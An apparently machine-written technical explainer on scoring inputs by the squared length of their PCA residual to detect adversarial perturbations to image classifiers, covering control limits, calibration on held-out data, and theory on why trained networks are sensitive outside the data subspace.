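# PCA residual norms as an anomaly score for adversarial noise

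## What PCA keeps of a data point and what it leaves over

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many correlated measurements by the few directions in which they vary most. It also yields a simple anomaly detector. A defender fits PCA to nominal data, meaning normal data that nobody has attacked, and keeps the leading directions. The defender then projects each new point onto those directions and measures the length of the residual, the part of the point that the projection leaves over. If the residual is unusually long, the detector flags the point. Researchers in machine-learning security have used this detector to look for inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model will misjudge them.

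The use of the residual's squared length to detect anomalies came out of quality control. *A Compressed PCA Subspace Method for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (Ding and Kolaczyk, 2011) traces it to Jackson and Mudholkar, who proposed it as a test statistic in 1979, following a suggestion that Jackson and Morris had made for photographic processing. Engineers later used it to monitor industrial systems, and others applied it to financial data and internet traffic. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes PCA as the default baseline among detectors that score a point by its reconstruction error. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) builds on the same squared length to detect inputs unlike the training data.

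### From a data point to a score

Take a data point x made of d numbers. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, one number for each of three colours at each pixel. The mean μ of the nominal data is the list of the d averages. The covariance matrix C is a d-by-d table that the defender computes from n nominal points x1, …, xn:

C = [(x1 − μ)(x1 − μ)ᵀ + … + (xn − μ)(xn − μ)ᵀ] / (n − 1)

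The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each number. An entry off the diagonal is positive when two numbers tend to be above their means together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so the entry for a neighbouring pair is usually large and positive.

An eigenvector of C is a direction v that multiplication by C only rescales, so Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the nominal data along v. A covariance matrix has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The principal components v1, …, vd are these eigenvectors, scaled to length 1 and sorted so that λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ … ≥ λd.

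The defender keeps the first k components as the columns of a matrix V. Their linear combinations form the principal subspace, P. The remaining d − k components, along which nominal data vary least, are the tail components. Scoring a new point x then takes three steps.

1. Subtract the mean, which gives the centred point x − μ.
2. Project the centred point onto P, which gives VVᵀ(x − μ). (Multiplying by Vᵀ produces k coordinates, one for each kept direction, and multiplying by V turns those coordinates back into a list of d numbers.)
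3. Subtract the projection. The result is the residual r = (x − μ) − VVᵀ(x − μ), and the score is its squared length, Q = ‖r‖².

Engineers also call Q the squared prediction error. Bin, Zhao and Shen (2015), in *Abnormal Subspace Sparse PCA for Anomaly Detection and Interpretation*, prove that Q equals the sum of the centred point's squared coordinates along the tail components. Q therefore doesn't depend on where a point lies within P. A point in P scores zero even if it is a thousand times further from the mean than any nominal point.

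Of all flat k-dimensional subspaces through the mean, P leaves the smallest total of squared residuals over the data used for fitting, a standard property that the software manual SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure* states. How large that total is depends on k. Practitioners usually describe their choice of k by the retained variance level, the share of total variance that the kept components account for:

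retained variance level = (λ1 + … + λk) / (λ1 + … + λd)

Analysts commonly fix the retained variance level at 90% or 95% and take the smallest k that reaches it, though other rules exist. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), which looks for an image classifier's confident mistakes, uses 90% in one of its comparisons. Ding and Kolaczyk note that for nominal data the mean of Q is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, so at a retained variance level of 95%, the mean Q of clean points is 5% of the total variance.

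### Attacks, their size, and how to grade a detector

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker adds to an input x so that a model errs on x + δ. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, files this under evasion attacks, which happen at deployment, once training is over. For a classifier, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write it as two conditions. The class that the network finds most probable for x + δ must differ from the correct class of x, and the size of δ must not exceed a budget ε. Three measures of size are common:

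- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, √(δ1² + … + δd²).
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number.
- The L0 norm is the count of numbers that change at all.

None of these norms tracks human perception well. For example, *Deep Latent Defence* (2019) points out that shifting or rotating a picture can produce an enormous norm even though a viewer sees no important difference.

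The score and the attack budget often measure size differently. Q is a squared L2 length, while the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images, is an L∞ limit of 8/255 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. Switching one number from 0 to 1 gives an L2 length of only 1, yet exceeds the L∞ limit by a factor of almost 32. A faint change to every pixel can therefore have more length for Q to pick up than an obvious change to one.

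*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) evaluates detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. If three clean inputs score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and two attacked inputs score 0.03 and 0.12, the attacked input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A figure well below 50% means attacks tend to lower the score.

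Because the AUROC needs no threshold, researchers can use it to compare detectors before deciding how many false alarms are tolerable. But it doesn't account for how rare attacks are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel mention very unequal base rates as a weakness of the measure. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a threshold that flags 1% of clean inputs produces about a hundred false alarms for every attack, even when the AUROC is excellent.

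Any such figure also depends on what the attacker knows. NIST classifies attacks by knowledge of the machine-learning system: white-box attackers know everything about it, black-box attackers little or nothing, and grey-box attackers something in between. An attacker may know every parameter of the classifier without knowing that a detector is also in use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call an attack "zero-knowledge" when the attacker is unaware of the defence. They regard surviving such attacks as a bare minimum that implies nothing about stronger ones. They want evaluations to use adaptive attackers, who know how the defence works and design the perturbation to get past it, because of a principle from cryptography that a defender may keep a replaceable key secret but should not count on keeping the method secret.

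A detector can perform much worse against an attack designed to evade it. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The detector scored each image by its average distance to its ten nearest clean neighbours in the network's internal representation, which is a geometric score but different from Q. On one version of CLIP and one collection of photographs, the AUROC fell from 100% against an attack that ignored the detector to 61% against one that was also designed to keep this distance small.

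### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the data have mean zero and the defender keeps a single direction, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Clean data have variance 9 along v and variance 0.01 along each of the two tail components, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). Keeping v then retains 9/9.02, or 99.8%, of the variance, and clean points have an average Q of 0.02.

The clean point (3, 3, 0.1) has a coordinate of (3 + 3)/√2, or about 4.24, along v. Multiplying v by that coordinate gives the projection (3, 3, 0). Subtracting the projection from the point leaves the residual (0, 0, 0.1), which has length 0.1.

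Suppose an attacker adds (0.2, −0.2, 0.1). The 0.2 and −0.2 cancel in the coordinate along v, so the projection does not move and the whole perturbation goes into the residual, whose length rises to √0.12, about 0.35. If the attacker adds (0.2, 0.2, 0) instead, the projection moves to (3.2, 3.2, 0) and the residual does not change.

| Change added | L2 size of the change | Resulting point | Projection | Residual | Residual length | Q |
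|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (3, 3, 0.1) | (3, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.30 | (3.2, 2.8, 0.2) | (3, 3, 0) | (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.28 | (3.2, 3.2, 0.1) | (3.2, 3.2, 0) | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The two changes have the same L∞ norm, 0.2, and nearly the same L2 norm, but one raises Q to six times the clean average and the other doesn't change it. They differ in their off-subspace part, the component at right angles to P, which is the only part of a perturbation that can change Q. An attacker unaware of the detector will use whichever change fools the model most easily, while an adaptive attacker will look for one like (0.2, 0.2, 0).

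### Two claims in one assumption

The case for using Q against attacks rests on an assumption that is really two claims:

- Nominal data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.
- Adversarial noise does not.

Either can fail while the other holds. If the tail variances in the example were 1 each instead of 0.01, the average clean Q would be 2. An attack that adds 0.11 to Q would then be lost in the ordinary variation among clean points, even though the noise lies entirely outside P. With the original variances, the data lie very close to the line along v, but (0.2, 0.2, 0) still goes undetected.

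The claim about data has good support for images. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of a single CIFAR-10 class occupy about 10 dimensions by one method and about 20 by another, out of 3,072. The lower figure is a participation ratio, (λ1 + … + λd)² / (λ1² + … + λd²), which roughly counts the large eigenvalues. However, because the ratio squares the eigenvalues, a long tail of tiny ones hardly affects it, and Q adds up that tail. For example, ten eigenvalues of 1 and 3,000 eigenvalues of 0.0005 have a participation ratio of about 13, but the 3,000 small ones hold 13% of the variance.

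The estimate of 20 comes from distances between neighbouring images and counts degrees of freedom on a surface that may be curved. Ruff and colleagues also allow for curvature when they describe the general assumption behind reconstruction methods, that data lie near some lower-dimensional surface. PCA, however, needs the surface to be flat or nearly flat. A circle has one degree of freedom but needs two flat dimensions to contain it, and strongly curved data can need many more. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore encouraging for a PCA detector but not sufficient.

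Hendrycks and Gimpel reported in 2016 that adversarial images put abnormal weight on low-ranked components. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) likewise found that clean and attacked images are similar along the major components but differ along the least significant ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, keeping ten components, found longer residuals for attacked images in CLIP's internal representation. These observations are about particular attacks and do not explain why an attack would avoid P.

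*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) suggests that attackers have to avoid the most significant components because noise there would be visible to the human eye. This reasoning seems insufficient, because a budget of 8/255 per pixel already keeps every permitted change faint, including changes along the leading components. An attacker would have reason to avoid P only if changes inside it were worse at fooling the model, which depends on how the model responds to its inputs.

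## How added noise raises the residual and when it sets off an alarm

A detector based on Q raises an alarm when Q exceeds a control limit. Clean points have residuals too, so the limit should depend on how much Q varies among them. To set off the alarm, a perturbation has to add enough to Q to stand out from that variation.

### How Q varies on clean data

Suppose that nominal data follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. A clean point's coordinates along the tail components are then independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variances λk+1, …, λd. Q is the sum of their squares, which Ding and Kolaczyk write as

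Q = λk+1 Zk+1² + … + λd Zd²

where each Zi is an independent standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of such a variable has mean 1 and variance 2. Q therefore has variance 2Σλi² around its mean of Σλi, with both sums running over the tail components. The formula for the mean holds for any distribution with these variances, but the formula for the variance needs the Gaussian assumption.

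Suppose the data have d = 100 dimensions, the defender keeps k = 20 components, and each of the 80 tail components has variance 0.01. The mean of Q is then 80 × 0.01 = 0.8. Its variance is 2 × 80 × 0.0001 = 0.016, so its standard deviation is 0.126.

When all tail variances equal λ, as here, Q/λ follows a chi-square distribution with d − k degrees of freedom, and the limit comes from a standard table. A chi-square variable with 80 degrees of freedom exceeds 112.3 in 1% of cases, so a defender who accepts false alarms on 1% of clean points would set the limit on Q at 112.3 × 0.01, or 1.123.

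Real tail variances are rarely equal, and when they differ, Q has no such simple distribution. Ding and Kolaczyk treat Q as approximately normal because d − k is usually large. In the example, a normal approximation puts the 1% limit at 0.8 + 2.326 × 0.126, or 1.094. About 1.6% of clean points exceed that limit, because Q has a longer right tail than a normal distribution. The relative error is larger for stricter limits. A normal limit meant to give 0.1% false alarms gives about 0.3%.

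### The Jackson–Mudholkar limit

Jackson and Mudholkar's 1979 paper supplies a better approximation, which engineers still use. Write

- θ1 = Σλi, θ2 = Σλi² and θ3 = Σλi³, summed over the tail components
- h0 = 1 − 2θ1θ3 / (3θ2²)

The limit for a false-alarm rate α is then

Qα = θ1 [1 + θ2h0(h0 − 1)/θ1² + zα h0 √(2θ2)/θ1]^(1/h0)

Here θ1 is the mean of Q, 2θ2 is its variance, and θ3 reflects its skewness. A standard normal variable exceeds zα with probability α, so zα is 2.326 for α = 1%. Q is skewed, but (Q/θ1) raised to the power h0 is close to normal, so the bracket contains the limit for this transformed score, and the outer power 1/h0 converts the limit back to the scale of Q.

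In the example, θ1 = 0.8, θ2 = 0.008 and θ3 = 0.00008, so h0 = 1/3 and the transformation is a cube root. The 1% limit is 1.123, the same as the chi-square value to three decimals.

Papers usually print the formula with √(2θ2h0²) in place of the h0√(2θ2) above, which is wrong when h0 is negative. Yu and Sun (2012), in *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, and *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) both print it this way. The two expressions are equal when h0 is positive, but h0 can be negative when a few tail components are much larger than the rest, and squaring it loses the sign. Raising positive numbers to a negative power reverses their order, so the term with zα must then be negative too.

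Yu and Sun prefer George Box's older approximation, which treats Q as g times a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom. Setting g = θ2/θ1 and h = θ1²/θ2 matches the mean and variance of Q. They note that the two limits are close when θ2² ≈ θ1θ3. They recommend Box's limit because they consider this condition uncommon, but a disagreement between the two approximations doesn't show which one is wrong.

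In this example, the total tail variance is still 0.8, but one tail component has a variance of 0.4 and the remaining 79 share the other 0.4 equally. The table compares limits intended to give a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Approximation | Limit, equal tail | Actual false alarms | Limit, one large component | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.094 | 1.6% | 2.12 | 3.8% |
| Box | 1.123 | 1.0% | 2.67 | 1.7% |
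| Jackson–Mudholkar | 1.123 | 1.0% | 4.34 | 0.2% |

With one large component, Box's limit produces too many false alarms, and the Jackson–Mudholkar limit is so high that it would miss attacks unnecessarily. (With the wrong sign, the Jackson–Mudholkar formula gives 0.17, which is below the average clean score.) A large number of tail components usually justifies the normal approximation, but it doesn't here. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) explains why for a sum of the same form, which approaches a normal distribution only if every direction's share of the variation is negligible.

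The large component also makes detection harder whichever limit the defender uses. The standard deviation of Q rises from 0.126 to 0.57 while its mean stays at 0.8. A perturbation that adds 0.8 to Q now raises it by 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 6.3 when the tail variances are equal.

### Q as part of a likelihood

One can also justify Q without any reference to quality control. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point where the probability density of nominal data is at or below some threshold. Probabilistic PCA provides such a density. It models a point as the mean, plus a random Gaussian combination of k directions, plus Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. Under this model, the negative logarithm of the density at x is

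constant + ½(c1²/λ1 + … + ck²/λk) + Q/(2σ²)

where c1, …, ck are the coordinates of the centred point inside P. The last term is the part of the negative log-likelihood that comes from outside the subspace. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, justify the squared residual in this way when they use it to find defects in photographs of industrial products.

Scoring by Q alone omits the middle term, which penalises points that lie unusually far out within P. Engineers often track that distance with a second statistic.

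The derivation also assumes that the tail variances are equal. If they differ, a Gaussian likelihood divides each squared tail coordinate by its own variance, whereas Q adds the squared coordinates without weights. A perturbation that moves a point by 0.1 along a tail component with variance 0.0001 moves it ten standard deviations, which would be extremely unlikely under the Gaussian model. The same perturbation typically adds only about 0.01 to Q, which would be too little to notice if the standard deviation of Q were 0.126.

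### Why the Gaussian limit misfires

In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004) applied the Jackson–Mudholkar limit to traffic on two internet backbone networks. They set the limit for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one per thousand measurements. Using one method of identifying the true anomalies, they counted 1 false alarm in 999 normal measurements in the first week on the Sprint network, none in 997 in the second week, and 10 in 1,002 on the Abilene network. They attribute the higher Abilene count partly to noisy data that made true anomalies harder to identify. They also cite Jensen and Solomon's finding that the limit changes little even when the data are far from Gaussian.

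That robustness has limits, because Q varies more when the tail coordinates have heavy-tailed distributions. If the coordinates are independent, the variance of Q is Σλi²(κi − 1), where κi is the kurtosis of coordinate i, a measure of how heavy its tails are. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, which recovers 2Σλi². The Laplace distribution has heavier tails and a kurtosis of 6. If every tail coordinate in the 100-dimensional example were Laplace, the standard deviation of Q would be 0.2, and the limit of 1.123 would be only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.6 under the Gaussian model.

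In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) found that residuals in network traffic had longer tails than a Gaussian, and they replaced the usual alarm threshold with one based on a Laplace distribution.

Dependence among the coordinates can raise the false-alarm rate much more than heavy tails in each coordinate. Suppose half of a set of clean images are smooth and half are textured, and the data within each group are Gaussian. Each tail component has variance 0.005 in the smooth images and 0.015 in the textured ones, so the overall average is still 0.01. The average Q is then 0.4 for smooth images and 1.2 for textured ones, and nearly two-thirds of the clean textured images exceed the Gaussian limit of 1.123. The overall false-alarm rate is about 32% instead of the intended 1%. Adding more tail components would not help, because texture raises all of them together, so the variation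 doesn't average out.

In *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009) found that Q was badly calibrated on real data. They fitted PCA to two days of measurements from one link of a Swiss internet provider and kept 8 of 28 components, which held more than 95% of the variance. They transformed and rescaled Q so that it would have mean 0 and variance 1 if the theory held, but its mean was 10.58 even on the data used for fitting. For one type of traffic, catching 90% of anomalies meant also flagging 49% of normal measurements.

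Brauckhoff and colleagues blame dependence among the errors, which they trace to patterns over time. Subtracting the mean and removing daily and weekly cycles lowered the mean of the rescaled score to 2.2. The detector then caught more than 95% of anomalies with 22% false alarms.

Dependence over time probably does not explain the whole bias. Over the points used for fitting, the average of Q equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues (apart from a factor of (n − 1)/n) whether or not the measurements depend on one another. The bias presumably enters through the power transformation, which is sensitive to the shape of Q's distribution. A bias alone cannot explain the poor trade-off between detections and false alarms, since a defender can always move the limit. Removing the cycles must have made the residuals of anomalies easier to distinguish from those of normal traffic.

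### Setting the limit from held-out data

A simpler way to set the limit, without distributional formulas, is to hold out some nominal data, fit PCA to the rest, and use a high quantile of the held-out points' scores. For a 1% false-alarm rate with 999 held-out scores, the limit can be the tenth largest. A new clean point from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of exceeding that limit. This holds even if the data are not Gaussian or the coordinates are dependent.

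The 1% is an average over possible held-out samples. For any one sample of 999 points, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so it could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. A defender who wants a 0.1% rate needs many more held-out points, because with 999 the limit would depend on the largest score alone.

The points used to fit PCA are poor substitutes for held-out points, because PCA fits P to make their residuals small. As an extreme example, suppose a defender fits PCA to 60 points in 100 dimensions. Once the mean is subtracted, those points span at most 59 dimensions. If the defender keeps 59 components, every fitting point has Q = 0, while new clean points generally have Q > 0.

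This also affects the theoretical limits. Jackson and Mudholkar assumed a known covariance matrix, which they considered reasonable for many quality-control applications. The assumption is less reasonable for images with thousands of pixels and a modest number of examples.

Camacho, Pérez-Villegas and colleagues, in *PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Network Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, recommend a compromise that wastes no data. The defender starts with a theoretical limit, leaves out each nominal point in turn and scores it, then adjusts the limit until the share of these points above it matches the intended false-alarm rate.

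Setting the limit on held-out data corrects the false-alarm rate but can't restore lost sensitivity. For the mixture of smooth and textured images, the correct 1% limit is about 1.62. Smooth images have an average Q of 0.4, so a perturbation that adds 0.8 raises their Q to 1.2 on average, still well below the limit.

### What a perturbation adds

Let r be the residual of a clean point x, and let an attacker add a perturbation δ. Projection onto P is a linear operation, so the residual of the sum is the sum of the residuals. The new residual is r + δ⊥, where

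δ⊥ = δ − VVᵀδ

is the off-subspace part of the perturbation. Expanding the squared length gives

Q(x + δ) = ‖r + δ⊥‖² = Q(x) + 2⟨r, δ⊥⟩ + ‖δ⊥‖²

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The last term is never negative. The middle term, called the cross term, is positive if δ⊥ points broadly in the same direction as the existing residual and negative if it points broadly in the opposite direction.

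In the earlier three-dimensional example, the clean residual was (0, 0, 0.1) and the attacker added (0.2, −0.2, 0.1), all of it outside P. The clean score is 0.01, the cross term is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the squared length of the perturbation is 0.09. They add up to Q = 0.12, as before. If the attacker adds (0.2, −0.2, −0.1) instead, the cross term becomes −0.02 and Q is 0.08.

If the attacker adds the same δ to every input, the cross term averages to zero because the residuals of nominal data average to zero, so the mean of Q rises by ‖δ⊥‖². Random noise independent of r raises the mean of Q by the mean of ‖δ⊥‖².

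For a particular input, though, Q falls if the cross term is negative and outweighs the squared length, which happens when ‖δ⊥‖² < −2⟨r, δ⊥⟩. An attacker can reduce Q to zero by choosing δ⊥ = −r. Slightly smoothing a picture could also lower Q, since it removes fine detail that the leading components may not capture. Most attacks compute δ from the input x, so δ⊥ may be related to r.

Lakhina and colleagues give a condition that guarantees detection whatever the cross term. Let L be the square root of the control limit, so that the detector flags residuals longer than L. If the clean point was below the limit and δ⊥ is longer than 2L, the detector must flag the noisy point. The clean residual r can shorten δ⊥ by at most ‖r‖, which is no more than L, so the new residual is still longer than L. In the 100-dimensional example with equal tail variances, L is √1.123, or about 1.06, so detection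 is guaranteed when δ⊥ is longer than 2.12. A much shorter δ⊥ is usually enough, because only a carefully aimed one cancels much of the residual.

Under the Gaussian model we can say how often it suffices. For a fixed perturbation, the cross term has variance 4Σλiδi², where δi is the perturbation's coordinate along tail component i. The perturbed score therefore has

- mean Σλi + ‖δ⊥‖²
- variance 2Σλi² + 4Σλiδi²

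Ding and Kolaczyk calculate the probability of detecting a shift of length γ outside the subspace, using the same mean and variance with all tail variances equal to 1. In one of their settings, with 10,000 dimensions, 30 kept components and a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean residual has a length of about 100. Their formula gives a detection probability of roughly 18% for γ = 10 and 87% for γ = 20, so a shift one-fifth as long as the clean residual usually sets off the alarm.

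### Where undirected noise falls

How much of a perturbation lies outside P? For noise with no preferred direction, the answer follows from counting dimensions. The squared coordinates of δ along the d components add up to ‖δ‖². By symmetry, each coordinate receives the same share on average, which is ‖δ‖²/d. The tail contains d − k of them, so

average of ‖δ⊥‖² = ‖δ‖² × (d − k)/d

The fraction is the same for any k-dimensional subspace P, regardless of the data or how the defender chose P. The noise doesn't need to be Gaussian either. If someone changes every pixel by 8/255 up or down according to independent coin flips, the average fraction outside P is still (d − k)/d.

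With d = 100 and k = 20, on average 80% of the energy (squared L2 norm) of undirected noise lies outside the subspace. This share varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points. Noise of L2 norm 0.5 has energy 0.25 and raises Q by 0.2 on average, or 1.6 clean standard deviations. Noise of norm 1 raises Q by 0.8 on average, or 6.3 standard deviations.

The table uses the limit of 1.123, at which 1% of clean points cause false alarms.

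| L2 norm of undirected noise | Average rise in Q | Rise in clean standard deviations | Chance that Q falls | Share flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 13% | 3% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 21% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 6.3 | under 0.001% | 99% | 99.9% |

Doubling the norm of the noise quadruples the average rise in the residual, so detection goes from poor to nearly certain over a narrow range of norms. A fairly high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false-alarm rate. At norm 0.5, the AUROC is 84%, but the detector misses about four in five noisy points at a 1% false-alarm rate.

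Noise of norm 1 changes each coordinate by about 0.1, the standard deviation of clean data along each tail component. No single coordinate would look odd, but the noise stands out in Q because Q adds up 80 such changes. For a fixed amount of noise per coordinate, Q rises on average in proportion to d − k, while its standard deviation on clean data grows only as √(d − k) if the tail variances stay equal. With 8,000 tail components instead of 80, noise with a tenth of the energy per coordinate would produce the same rise of 6.3 standard deviations.

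The same energy inside P would be hard to detect even with a score that measured it, because clean points already differ so much along the leading components. Suppose each of the 20 kept components has variance 1, which makes the retained variance level 96%. On clean data, the sum of squared coordinates inside P has mean 20 and standard deviation 6.3. Undirected noise with energy 1 entirely inside P would raise that sum by 1 on average, or 0.16 standard deviations. The same energy entirely outside P would raise Q by 1, or 7.9 standard deviations.

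These calculations assume that the noise has no preferred direction. Adversarial noise does have one, because attackers often follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. The share of its energy outside P could therefore be anything from none to all, and counting dimensions alone can't determine it. If a perturbation of norm 1 had only 20% of its energy outside P, it would raise Q by 0.2 on average, and the detector would catch about a fifth of such attacks instead of 99%.

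## Why trained networks are sensitive to changes outside the data subspace

When an attack follows the gradient, the share of its energy outside P depends on how strongly the model responds along the tail components. Clean data hardly vary in those directions, so training teaches the model little about how to respond to them. Several research groups argue that ordinary training leaves networks highly sensitive to changes in these directions. They disagree about why, which matters for Q.

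### Boundary tilting in a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes f(x) = wᵀx + b and predicts the class from the sign of f. The gradient of f is w at every point, so the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction runs along w. Its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the share of its energy outside P is ‖w⊥‖²/‖w‖², where w⊥ is the part of w outside P.

Training constrains w⊥ only weakly. Component i, with weight wi, contributes wi²λi to the variance of f on nominal data, so when λi is tiny, even a large wi barely changes the outputs on that data.

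Suppose two classes sit at +3 and −3 along a kept direction, and the data have a standard deviation of 0.1 along a single tail component. One classifier has weight 1 on the kept direction and ignores the tail. Another has the same weight on the kept direction but also has weight 5 on the tail component. The tail term adds a standard deviation of 0.5 to outputs of ±3, so with Gaussian data the second classifier errs on about one clean point in a billion. The two classifiers' accuracies on clean data are practically indistinguishable, but they behave very differently under attack.

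| | Tail weight 0 | Tail weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest successful perturbation | 3 | 0.59 |
| Share of its energy outside P | 0% | 96% |
| Amount it adds to Q (clean average 0.01) | 0 | 0.33 |

(The figures are for a point with a tail coordinate of zero.)

Tanay and Griffin call this effect boundary tilting in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They show that a linear classifier's vulnerability depends on the angle between its weight vector w and the line joining the two class means. Tilting the boundary along a low-variance component can make the classifier arbitrarily vulnerable without affecting its performance.

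Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilting of the boundary to overfitting. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* gives the example of a training point that an untilted boundary would misclassify. Tilting the boundary classifies that point correctly but leaves the classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. L2 regularisation discourages the tilt by penalising the squared length of the weights, and with enough of it the classifier misclassifies that point instead of tilting the boundary. In experiments with support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, Tanay and Griffin found strong adversarial examples when regularisation was very low. With very high regularisation, w approached the line between the class means.

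Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, created such tilts on purpose. They took networks that others had trained and made their linear layers more sensitive to low-variance components, without affecting performance. An accuracy test can therefore miss the weakness, but the result does not show that ordinary training produces it.

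A linear classifier need not tilt. Tanay and Griffin made 100-by-100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class spread almost all its weight evenly over the right half. The only way to change its prediction was to turn the right half grey and then the other colour, which a person would also notice. PCA would rank this black-to-white direction first, because its variance is 1,250 and that of each noisy pixel is 1/12. An attack on this classifier would lie almost entirely inside P, even with k = 1.

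### Weights that gradient descent never updates

For neural networks, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found a source of sensitivity that doesn't depend on overfitting. They study a network with d inputs and m hidden neurons,

N(x) = u1 σ(w1ᵀx) + … + um σ(wmᵀx)

where σ(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron is active if its input wiᵀx is positive. The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class. At the start, every entry of every wi is a random Gaussian number with variance 1/d, and each ui is +1/√m or −1/√m at random. Gradient descent then adjusts the wi and leaves the ui alone.

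The main assumption is that all the training data lie exactly in a linear subspace P, which leaves ℓ dimensions outside it. P passes through the origin, while PCA's subspace passes through the data mean, so the two agree when the inputs are centred.

1. The derivative of N(x) with respect to wi is ui x if neuron i is active and zero if it is not. Either way it is a multiple of x.
2. Every training point lies in P, so every update to wi lies in P too.
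3. The part of wi outside P, written ŵi, therefore keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. Its squared length is about ℓ/d.
4. On clean data ŵi has no effect, because ŵiᵀx = 0 for every x in P. If an attacker adds a change δ outside P, however, the neuron's input shifts by ŵiᵀδ.

The gradient of N at a clean point is the sum of ui wi over the active neurons. Let k be the number of active neurons (in this theorem it does not mean the number of kept components). The part of the gradient outside P is then a sum of k independent random vectors with an average squared length of ℓ/(md) each. Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16),

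length of the gradient outside P ≥ √(kℓ / (2md))

Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal components account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in those 216 dimensions, ℓ would be 2,856. With half the neurons active, the bound would be 0.48 and the typical length 0.68. If the network responded linearly, a change of length 1.5 outside P would be enough to reduce an output of 1 to zero.

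Real networks of this kind do not respond linearly, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Theorem 5.1 deals with this by using a direction other than the gradient. For a clean input with a positive output, take

z = α × (sum of ŵi over neurons with negative ui − sum of ŵi over neurons with positive ui)

Adding z raises the input of each neuron that pushes the output down by about αℓ/d, and lowers the input of each neuron that pushes it up. The other neurons' vectors interfere by an amount of order α√(ℓm)/d, so ℓ has to be well above m. The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With high probability, z then changes the sign of the output, and

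‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 × N(x0) × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons that push against the current prediction. Apart from its sign and length, z is the same for every input in P, which makes it a universal perturbation. It also lies entirely outside P, so it would raise Q from zero to ‖z‖².

The constants are too loose to describe a real network. With d = 3,072 and ℓ = 2,856, the condition on ℓ allows at most eight hidden neurons. If two of the eight are active and their contributions have the opposite sign to the prediction, the bound on the perturbation's length is 47 for an output of 1, while the largest possible distance between two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is 55. The theorem is more useful for showing how the perturbation scales. If the lengths of the data points grow like √d and the outputs grow much more slowly, the perturbation becomes small relative to the data.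 Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their proof technique.

Since the starting weights cause the problem, shrinking them should reduce it. If the starting entries have standard deviation β, the gradient outside P is at most β√(2kℓ/m), again with high probability. L2 regularisation also works, because nothing else changes ŵi during training. Each training step multiplies ŵi by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength. For example, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, ŵi shrinks to 61% of its starting length after 10,000 steps and to 0.7% after 100,000.

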